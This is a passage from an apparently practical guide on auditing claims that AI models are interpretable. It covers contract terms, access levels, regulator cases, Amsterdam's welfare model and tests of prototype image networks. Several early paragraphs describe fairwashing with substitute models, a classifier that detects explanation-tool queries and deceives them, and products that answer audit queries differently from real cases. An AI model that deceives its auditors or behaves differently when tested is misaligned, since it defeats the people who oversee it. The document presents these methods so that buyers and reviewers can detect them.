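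The argument works as follows. Suppose a lender's real model, f, uses permitted information x, such as income and debt, and forbidden information d, such as ethnicity. It refuses an applicant whose details are x₀ and d₀. The lender can now find a second model, g, that uses only permitted information and also refuses her:

g(x₀) = f(x₀, d₀)

Such a model, g, always exists, since it could refuse everyone with her income and debt. The lender then explains g instead of the model that made the decision. The explanation is correct for g, does not mention ethnicity and fits the decision she received, so no one can detect the substitution from her case alone.

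A reviewer can check for hidden use of ethnicity by submitting pairs of applicants who have the same permitted details but different ethnicities. The lender's explanation uses only the permitted details, so it must treat both applicants alike. If the model gives them different results, that proves the explanation does not describe the model. If 2% of such pairs would reveal a contradiction, a reviewer who tested 149 random pairs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But she would need permission to submit invented applicants and a way to change the ethnicity the model receives. If the lender takes ethnicity from a surname or another database, the application may not have an ethnicity field for her to change.

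Even a clean result rules out only contradictions common enough for the test to find. The lender might also recognise the test cases and answer them with g. It would then pass any number of tests without changing how it treats customers.

Fairwashing is the use of an acceptable-looking model to stand in for a biased one, and experiments show that the substitute can closely imitate the original. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on income and re-arrest data, then searched for short rule lists that imitated each forest's decisions while showing less disparity between groups. On the income data, they found a list that agreed with the forest on about nine people in ten and roughly halved the gap between men and women. An auditor who read only that list would have underestimated the bias in the forest's decisions.

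*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a model can deceive the tools used to explain it. These tools query a model with altered versions of a case, many of which don't resemble a real person. The researchers built a classifier that detected such queries. It decided realistic cases by race alone and artificial ones by an irrelevant input, which the tools often reported as the main factor. An auditor who ran LIME herself, using only the vendor's interface, could therefore get the wrong answer even if the tool worked correctly.

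These experiments concern explanations of opaque models, but a reviewer cannot assume that a vendor of an inherently interpretable model has no second model. The vendor could display a simple rule list while something else makes the decisions. This deception is easier to detect when the vendor claims that the rule list is the model. A post-hoc explanation can occasionally disagree with the model and still be a decent approximation, whereas one unexplained disagreement disproves the vendor's claim. If the rule list agrees with the real decisions 90% of the time, testing 29 random cases gives a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

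Publishing the whole model in advance also prevents the vendor from choosing a new explanation for each case. The breast-lesion score has five yes-or-no inputs, so there are at most 32 combinations, and a reviewer could try them all without seeing any code. She would then only need to confirm that the product uses no other input and scores real patients the same way. She could not check a prototype network this way, because she cannot tell from the output alone whether the network used the similarity scores it displays.

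When a vendor offers only an approximate explanation, the pattern of its mistakes can still be informative. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) compare disagreements between a model and the stand-in used to explain it across groups in *Washing the Unwashable*. A stand-in that makes a biased model look fair has to change more decisions in favour of one group than another. To check for this, the reviewer needs outputs from both models and each person's group, which a buyer may have to request explicitly.

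### Match the access to the test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Auditors with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets them see a model's weights and internal values, calculate how small changes affect the output, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access shows them how the developer built and tested the system, through materials such as data, code, documentation and internal evaluations.

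Auditors can learn things from each level of access that they cannot learn from the others. Outputs show how the deployed product behaves, which a copy of the weights may not, since the vendor can add filters or use another model in the product. With the full model, an auditor can change an internal value and see what happens, and search for failures that would take too long to find with ordinary queries. Documentation can reveal that test cases also appeared in the training data. Casper and colleagues base their argument on existing research rather than a trial of auditors with different levels of access, so it does not show how many more faults a particular audit would find with greater access. Still, an auditor checking a claim about a model's own computation clearly needs internal access, unless the vendor has published a complete, simple model.

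| What the reviewer wants to check | Kind of access | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a published points table, rule list or set of curves reproduces the decisions | Outputs | The complete published model, and a random sample of real decisions with their inputs |
| Whether changing an input has the effect the explanation predicts | Outputs | Permission to submit altered cases in bulk |
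| Whether users can understand and use the explanation | Outputs | The product as users will see it |
| Whether the model used the displayed prototypes or concepts | Full model | Internal values, and a copy in which the reviewer can edit them |
| How much of the output the residual accounts for | Full model | Signed contributions on the buyer's own cases |
| Whether a concept's name fits what activates it | Full model | Concept values for cases that independent people have labelled |
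| Whether the training labels taught the model something else | Documentation | Training data, labelling instructions and records of excluded cases |
| Whether an update changed the explanations | Full model or outputs | The old and new versions at the same time |

Full access lets a reviewer run tests on a neural network, even though it does not make the network readable. The contract should therefore specify what she may do with the model as well as what she may see.

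### The terms, step by step

Suppose a health authority wants to buy the knee X-ray model from the first section, which bases its arthritis grade on ten findings. It should start by turning the claim into a warranty, a promise in the contract whose breach has consequences. The claim sheet from the section on testable statements can become a schedule. Without a warranty, the vendor may argue that its standard terms exclude anything written on its website. The GSA clause deals with conflicting small print by taking precedence over the contractor's terms of service and click-through agreements. A buyer elsewhere could adapt this wording:

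> The grade depends on the X-ray only through the ten values displayed. If a user changes a value, the product recalculates the grade from the changed value. This warranty applies to the version identified in Schedule 1 and to every later version.

This wording covers how the model gets from the values to the grade, but not whether each value measures what it is named for. A separate warranty should state how closely each value agrees with radiologists' readings for the authority's own patients. The vendor should also warrant the accuracy of the grades separately, since a faithful explanation of a wrong grade would satisfy the wording above.

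Before awarding the contract, the authority needs a test copy that matches the product on sale and lets reviewers read and change the ten values. Comparing file hashes can confirm that the model files match. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The authority should choose its own suitable X-rays and keep them from the vendor until the test. It should also ask for the vendor's signed test reports and a description of the training data, including who labelled the findings and what they had been told.

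Once the product is in use, audit rights let the authority check that it still works as it did in the test. The product has to record the inputs, displayed values, grade and version for each case, so that the authority can draw a random sample and reproduce the grades on its test copy. Sampling real decisions also catches a vendor whose product treats test queries differently, provided the vendor cannot rewrite the records. Canada's directive is a good precedent for letting outside experts do this work. The contract should give regulators the same audit rights, and those rights should also cover any subcontractor that supplies the model.

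The contract needs a separate term for updates, because a new version can perform as well as the old one for different reasons. The two breast-lesion scores, for example, were about equally accurate but gave the same patient different risk estimates. An update from one to the other would pass an accuracy test, and a vendor required to report only worse performance would not have to report it.

The GSA clause requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a successor model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The contractor must also report a harmful material change within seven days of identifying it. Zava notes that this deadline can fall after the change, and recommends running the same cases through the current model and its successor. The health authority should require notice of any retraining, renamed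 finding or changed calculation, and should be able to keep the old version until the new one passes.

A confidentiality term can protect the vendor's weights and code without making the results secret. The authority should be free to give test reports to regulators and courts, publish whether the product passed, and tell patients the main reasons for a decision. GSA's March draft protected confidential documentation except where the law required disclosure. That rule works for design documents, but a buyer should reject any term that makes a patient's own result and the reasons for it the vendor's secret.

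Remedies should reflect what went wrong. If an explanation fails its test but the grades remain accurate, the authority might hide the explanation, pay less and give the vendor 30 days to correct it. If clinicians rely on the explanation to catch errors, the authority needs to be able to stop using the product immediately. If the vendor won the tender on its marks for interpretability, the contract should allow termination, because a discount would leave the losing bidders worse off for having been honest.

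GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of a language model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). If the government terminates for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, an agency could recover at most $500,000 of those costs. A buyer who expects a difficult replacement should estimate its cost before agreeing to a cap. The contract should also require the vendor to help identify people who received a false explanation, since they may have lost the chance to contest a decision.

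### What vendors object to

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection for some readable models than for opaque ones. A company can show a reviewer what a neural network does without revealing enough to copy it, but anyone who has seen the lesion score's two tables can reproduce the score. A vendor that spent years choosing five inputs has a legitimate reason not to publish them. It has much less reason to object to confidential inspection, and it cannot reasonably ask for credit for interpretability if it lets nobody inspect the model.

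One solution is to test the model on the vendor's premises. The vendor keeps the model on its own computer, while the reviewer brings her own code and test cases she has chosen herself, and takes away only the results. The weakness is that the vendor controls the machine, so the reviewer should check that the model's file hash matches the deployed product's and compare some of the results with real decisions. Casper and colleagues also describe remote interfaces through which auditors can run tests on a model's internal values without downloading its weights. If the vendor distrusts the buyer's staff, an independent laboratory can do the work under a confidentiality agreement.

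Some contractors cannot grant access because they do not own the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the June draft because a reseller cannot make a developer disclose intermediate steps. The final clause makes allowances for resellers on other matters. If another company retires a model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. That is fair to the reseller, but the buyer still lacks the evidence. A reseller that cannot obtain testing rights from the developer should not warrant that the model is interpretable, and the buyer should not award marks for the claim.

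Cost is a reasonable objection when the tests are out of proportion to the purchase. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, urged GSA to reduce compliance burdens and phase in the requirements. Other companies complained mainly about open-source models and the rules on ideological bias, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that after GSA published the final text, some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

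The work needed to test interpretability depends heavily on the model. Trying all 32 combinations in the lesion score would take an afternoon. Checking the knee model's findings requires radiologists, who would need 25 hours to label 500 X-rays at three minutes each. For a large language model with tens of thousands of concepts, a buyer could limit testing to those relevant to its intended use. Buyers of the same version can also share results. The buyer could reasonably pay for the first test, and the vendor for repeating any test the model fails.

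### When the claim is false

A buyer who finds that a vendor's claim was false may also be able to involve a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. The evidence required depends on factors such as the type of product, the consequences of a false claim, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that much, so a company that advertises "tests show our explanations match the model exactly" must already have those tests. A phrase such as "AI you can trust" may be too vague to enforce.

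The FTC has applied this rule to several AI companies. In December 2024, it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. Both orders require competent and reliable testing to support future claims of this kind.

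The most useful case for public buyers concerned Evolv, which had sold AI-based security scanners to many schools. In November 2024, the FTC accused the company of exaggerating how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. Besides correcting the advertising, the settlement gave some schools a practical remedy by letting them cancel their contracts.

State authorities can also act. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either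 to explain how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. It also agreed to tell customers about the product's limitations and potentially harmful uses.

None of these cases concerned interpretability, and no American regulator appears to have brought one over a claim that a model was inherently interpretable. IntelliVision is the closest precedent, because it involved an advertised property of the model that customers could not easily check. A case about interpretability would be easier to bring against a vendor that had signed a warranty specifying an output, tolerance and version than against one that had never defined the term.

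A signed warranty can also matter under the US False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if the statement was material to payment. The government would have to prove what the company knew, so an agency should save the sales material, the signed claim sheet and all test reports from the time of purchase. It should also record whether interpretability influenced its choice.

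## Test scoring models, trees and additive models

Vendors have their strongest case for inherent interpretability when the data are tabular, meaning that each case is a row of named inputs such as age, income and blood pressure. With a complete points table, decision tree or set of curves, a reviewer can recompute any output and compare it with the product's. If the outputs match on a large random sample of real cases, she can conclude that the explanation is faithful without having to trust the vendor. She still needs to know where the inputs came from and whether an equally good model would produce different reasons.

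### Rebuild the model from the documents

The reviewer should write her own version of the model from the disclosed formula, in a spreadsheet or a few lines of code, because rerunning the vendor's program would only show that it gives the same answer twice. She then enters the logged inputs from past decisions and compares her scores with the vendor's, which should agree apart from rounding. If 300 randomly chosen cases all match, she can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 1%.

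A mismatch may have a simple cause. The product might replace a missing income with the average, start an age band at 61 when the table starts it at 60, or reject anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. The vendor should add each of these rules to the explanation, because each can determine the outcome of a case.

The next step is to count the inputs and the interactions between them. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An Explainable Boosting Machine with 15 inputs has 15 curves, but there are 105 possible pairs, and the reader needs a separate two-dimensional chart for every pair the model includes. To check for undisclosed interactions, the reviewer can change two inputs separately and then together. If S is the score, a and b are the original values and a′ and b′ are the new ones, two inputs that don't interact must satisfy

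S(a′, b′) − S(a′, b) − S(a, b′) + S(a, b) = 0.

Suppose an extra €5,000 of debt raises a risk score by 3 points and a missed payment raises it by 4. In an additive model, the two together should raise it by 7. If they raise it by 10, the model has an interaction that the two curves don't show. The reviewer has to run this test on the score before it is converted to a probability, because the conversion is nonlinear and makes a purely additive model appear to have interactions.

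### An input that comes from another model

A product can pass all these tests and still be mostly opaque. In the invented credit score below, applicants need 60 points to get a loan. The account stability index runs from 0 to 100, and each index point adds 0.75 points to the score. This applicant's index is 40.

| Input | Applicant's points | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 8 | 10 |
| No missed payments in the past year | 10 | 10 |
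| Time at current address | 4 | 5 |
| Account stability index | 30 | 75 |
| Total | 52 | 100 |

Anyone can check the sum, but the index comes from a neural network that another company runs on the applicant's bank transactions and does not disclose. The index accounted for 45 of the 48 points she lost. The three readable inputs can affect the decision only when the index is between 46 and 80, because an applicant with an index of 46 or less always fails and one with 80 or more always passes.

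The reviewer should therefore trace every input back to something that a person recorded or an instrument measured, such as a date of birth or a bank balance. For each step, she should ask who calculated the value, from what data, and with which software and version. She can then estimate how much the product depends on the opaque index by giving everyone in a sample the average index value and counting the decisions that change.

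The version matters because the other company could retrain its network and change who gets a loan without changing the lender's table. If the lender can't access the network, its claim sheet should describe the product as a readable sum with an opaque input. The reviewer would then have to test the index like any other opaque model.

### Two explanations for the same predictions

Inputs that carry the same information cause a different problem. Suppose a housing association predicts evictions from the number of missed rent payments, x₁, and the number of reminder letters, x₂. It has always sent one letter per missed payment, so the two columns in its records are identical. Model A gives a risk score of 2x₁, and model B gives 2x₂.

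A tenant with three missed payments and three letters scores 6 on both. According to model A, the missed payments account for her entire score and the letters count for nothing. According to model B, it is the other way round. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, each to its own model. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because every formula of the form

a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂

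makes the same predictions. If a is 5, the formula becomes 5x₁ − 3x₂, and reminder letters appear to lower the risk of eviction.

The choice between models A and B starts to matter once the housing association stops sending letters, because a tenant with three missed payments then scores 6 on model A and 0 on model B. A reviewer who finds two nearly identical inputs should ask the vendor to present them as a single reason, such as "rent arrears", or to find cases where they differ.

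Refitting the model on resampled data is a more general way to find unstable explanations. The reviewer could draw 50 random halves of the training data, train a model on each with the vendor's own procedure, and explain the same 200 cases with all 50 models. She would then count how often the main reason for a decision changes.

Stable results can still mislead. In the eviction example, a training program that penalises large squared weights would choose 1x₁ + 1x₂ every time, while one that always tries the first column first would choose 2x₁ every time. Both results would look stable because of how the program works, rather than anything about tenants. The reviewer should therefore also reorder the columns and try a second training method.

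The choice of training method can change the explanation a great deal even when no two inputs are identical, and in real data they rarely are. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of training additive models on ten datasets, repeating the training five times on each. One dataset, from the dispute over the COMPAS score, has six inputs and covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The table shows three of the models that predicted reoffending.

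| Training method | AUC | Race | Length of stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees that always add the most informative input next | 0.745 | Little or no effect | Not compared |
| Smooth curves (splines) | 0.743 | Strong effect | Risk rises strongly |
| Curves with a penalty on every change in height (FLAM) | 0.742 | Clear effect | No effect |

These differences in AUC are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.015. Accuracy is therefore no basis for preferring one of the three accounts, and a vendor could publish whichever it liked. All three sets of curves would pass the rebuilding test.

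The first model's predictions may still depend on race, even though its curve for race is flat. Chang and colleagues explain that a method that favours few inputs can leave race out and pick up its effect through correlated inputs. They compared this method with the standard Explainable Boosting Machine, which takes the inputs in turn and did show an effect of race. The first method's prediction loss, a measure of error, was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so this is weak evidence. On census data about income, the first method's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category.

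An additive model's curves can also reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In records of intensive-care patients, Chang and colleagues found a sharp drop in predicted deaths where a measure of lung function equalled exactly 332. Hospitals often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A doctor who saw the drop could ask about it and find the problem. The spline model smoothed out the drop and underestimated the risk for other patients with values near 332.

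But a jump in a curve may also come from the training method. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based methods still learned abrupt jumps. A reviewer who sees a jump should count the records at that value before accepting a medical explanation.

### Questions that get harder as models grow

Following one calculation is one way to understand a model, but people also have other questions. A refused loan applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have got her the loan, or which few facts were enough to refuse her. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much computation it takes to answer such questions when the inputs and output are yes-or-no values.

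Their results for trees cover a wider class, free binary decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. In the table, "quick" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no known method is quick in every case.

| Question about a decision | Trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
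| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to reverse it? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder still) |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a yes? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The breast-lesion score shows why the second question is easy for linear models. If a clinic treats a score of 1 or more as urgent, the 67-year-old patient's case is not urgent, because she scored −4. The highest possible score is 9, for an irregular, spiky lesion in someone over 60. Her lesion has a sharp edge, which lowers this maximum by 5, and it isn't irregular, which lowers it by another 4. That leaves 0, so these two facts guarantee that her case isn't urgent, whatever the other three inputs are.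 A computer would do the same with a thousand inputs, starting with the facts that lower the maximum most and stopping once it fell below the threshold.

For a tree, the path a case follows is always a sufficient reason, but it may include irrelevant questions. For example, a tree's first question might be whether an applicant owns a car, with both branches then refusing anyone with three missed payments. The path for a refused applicant includes car ownership, although it made no difference. In a large tree, a path might have 25 questions, and finding the smallest sufficient set could take too long, but checking a proposed set is quick. A buyer can therefore require the vendor to supply a short reason for each decision and verify it herself.

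Vendors of trees and linear models can also calculate the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse a decision, which is close to what the CJEU suggested telling people in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But the calculation treats all changes as equally easy, so it might suggest one the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older.

Counting combinations is hard for linear models in general, but easier for many points-based scores. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can add one input at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations reach each total. For other linear models, random sampling gives a good estimate. All of these hardness results concern the worst case as models grow. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million combinations, so a laptop can try them all.

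Results from Barceló and colleagues support Lipton's warning that a model's family does not guarantee interpretability, though the researchers do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of it. A vendor should specify which questions its product can answer and how long each answer takes.

### When the plot is not the model

Some vendors supply plots in place of the formula. A common type, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model's average prediction varies with one input. To find the value for age 18, the plotting software changes every customer's age to 18, keeps the other inputs the same and averages the model's predictions.

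This can give a misleading picture of a good model. Suppose a car insurer's model correctly sets a premium of €1,200 for new drivers aged 18, and 60 of the insurer's 100 customers have decades of driving experience. The plotting software turns those 60 into 18-year-olds with decades of experience. No such driver appears in the model's training data, and the model returns €300 for each of them. The plot therefore shows an average of €660 at age 18, which no real 18-year-old pays.

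Huang and Hooker, who studied insurance pricing models, found that someone could also exploit this weakness. They altered a model's behaviour for combinations of inputs that hardly any real customers have. The plot for age then looked neutral, but predictions for real customers stayed largely the same.

Their finding concerns complex models. For an additive model without interactions, a partial dependence plot of the score has the same shape as the model's own curve, because the other inputs add the same average amount at every value of the plotted input. A vendor of such a model can hand over the curves, and a reviewer can confirm that they add up to the product's scores. If the vendor offers only partial dependence plots, the reviewer should ask why.

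Even a correct curve doesn't show how a model treats a group of people. A curve for age shows the effect of changing age alone, but younger drivers also have different cars and addresses. Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for real groups of customers. A Dutch city did this for a welfare model and found results that no one had expected from the model's readable structure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

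In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected annual savings of €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt, since people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

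Amsterdam had good reason to avoid an opaque model. A national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents and to the Dutch government's resignation in 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque alternatives. The algorithm was an Explainable Boosting Machine with 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that staff would be able to see which data had led to a flag.

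The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They also consulted widely. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but a council that included benefit recipients opposed it. Its members argued in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

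Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how outsiders tested the model. Few public bodies have given outsiders as much access as Amsterdam, which responded to a records request by releasing its code, documentation and several versions of the model. The journalists could see all 15 inputs and the threshold of 0.56 above which the model flagged an application. They could also run the model on applicants they had invented.

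The model's weaknesses were easier to find in its training data than in its curves. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If investigators had been harder on migrants, the model could learn to give higher scores to people with similar housing histories. The curve for the number of addresses would show how much each address added to the score, but not who tends to have moved often or whether the labels were fair.

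To look for bias, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' example of how the original model's results differed by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
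| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

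The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the other applicants. This removed most of the gap between the nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not compared.

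The city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people for investigation than before and was about as good as caseworkers at finding the right cases. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but the reversal in bias was harder to explain.

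Some of the difference may have been chance. If half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% difference would mean about 18 more women were wrongly flagged. Random variation would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. But he accepted that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating, and the project depended on being able to promise that.

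Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased too.

Amsterdam's openness let outsiders confirm the city's findings and discover the effect on parents. These results came mostly from disclosure and from following up real cases, which the city could also have done with a neural network. The bias tests needed each applicant's group, the model's decision and the result of an investigation, but not the curves. The readable structure made it easier to see what the model used, but it didn't make the labels fair or the predictions accurate.

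Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation but had to trust the figures. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. A vendor should save that split and the random settings used in training before anyone asks for an audit.

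Public descriptions can also remain in place after the evidence for them no longer holds. The Algorithm Register entry, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the city's conclusions from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and identifies cases better than a member of staff.

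## Test image models that explain themselves by prototypes or concepts

A reviewer cannot rebuild an image model from a table of points or a set of curves. As the first section explained, the arithmetic in a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model can be exact even if the model's labels are wrong. A score shown beside a sparrow's head may depend little on the head, and a value labelled "bone spur" may also carry information about something else. Researchers have found both problems in well-known models, and a regulator or buyer could repeat several of their tests.

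### How a prototype network measures similarity

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from the first section, compares the list of numbers for each grid cell of a photograph with the list stored for each prototype. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the formula:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first section's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 for the two sparrow heads correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

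Training pulls parts of each photograph towards the prototypes of its own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The developer then replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers from a real training image, so that there is a picture to display. Nothing in this procedure rewards the network for judging similarity the way people do. The network might match two heads because both have a dark stripe above the eye or because both photographs are slightly blurred, and the user would see the same two pictures either way.

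### Invisible noise and compressed photographs

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the pictures explain a decision only if parts that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and parts that look similar to people get similar scores. They trained their own copies of ProtoPNet and found exceptions in both directions.

The researchers first altered photographs, too slightly for a person to see, to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one photograph, the network had correctly matched a stored head to the bird's head, but after the change it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score. The network still classified the species correctly, so nobody checking its predictions would have noticed. Across 200 photographs, the researchers could move the match for at least one of the five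 best-matching prototypes 99.5% of the time for one network and 93.0% for another.

Someone has to design this noise, so the result matters most to a buyer worried about tampering. A second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression, which could cause problems by accident. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. One network got 80% of test photographs right when the same species' photographs were compressed, but 45% when none were. The test photographs of the other 100 species were the same both times, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression that people can barely see, and the displayed prototypes did not reveal this.

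A hospital could create the same problem by collecting its cancer scans from one clinic and its healthy scans from another. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images would have similar effects, but they tested only bird photographs. They also say prototypes remain useful in many cases.

Both faults have partial remedies. Compressing training photographs of all species at random made the similarity scores steadier, though not completely stable. The network then got about 75% right on the partly compressed test set and 76% on the original one. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate of the invisible changes from 99.5% to 34.0%, but also reduced the network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. A vendor that offers this repair should therefore report accuracy again afterwards.

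### Evidence from outside the highlighted box

Prototype networks usually draw a box around the part of the image that matched a prototype. The software makes the box by enlarging a coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and outlining the top 10% of values. Each score depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the box, although users will assume that the pixels in the box produced it. The box is therefore a post-hoc explanation, which an inherently interpretable model is not supposed to need.

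In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes on four prototype networks. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score, kept every pixel in its box unchanged, and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would lower that score as much as possible. If the box contained all the evidence, changes outside it could not affect the score.

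| Network | Average loss of similarity | After repair | Accuracy on the altered photographs | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |

For ProtoPNet, the box often moved, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species ranked above the original top prototype. A doctor shown a box around a lump could therefore be seeing only part of the reason for a high score.

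The developer makes the repair during training, by covering random patches of the photographs and penalising the network if a prototype's scores change when everything outside its region is removed. ProtoPNet lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs, although the penalty made training about 40% slower. The repair barely helped ProtoPool. A buyer can reasonably ask why a vendor has not tried it, but should test the vendor's own network, because results for one design do not apply to another.

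Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes, so their figures measure how much outside pixels can affect a score, not how often ordinary backgrounds do. A reviewer could learn more about everyday use by pasting in real backgrounds from other images. Schlinge and colleagues replace the enlarged grid with a method that traces each score back through the network to the pixels. This may produce a better picture, but the method is itself an added explanation, so its faithfulness also needs testing.

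### Birds explained with pictures of cars

ProtoViT, a bird classifier, stores parts of training photographs as prototypes and compares new photographs with them. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced each stored bird part with the closest car part, as measured by the network's internal numbers, then adjusted the model to restore its accuracy. The best version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with the bird prototypes. Two other versions scored 83.6% and 77.8%.

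The explanations were absurd. For one photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important reason was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Blue birds matched blue car parts, which suggests that the matches depended heavily on colour.

The researchers altered the model deliberately, so their result does not show that an ordinary ProtoViT's bird pictures are meaningless. But the altered model was accurate, and its arithmetic from similarity scores to species was as exact as before. Neither property is therefore evidence that the pictures explain anything, though both are commonly used to argue for trusting them.

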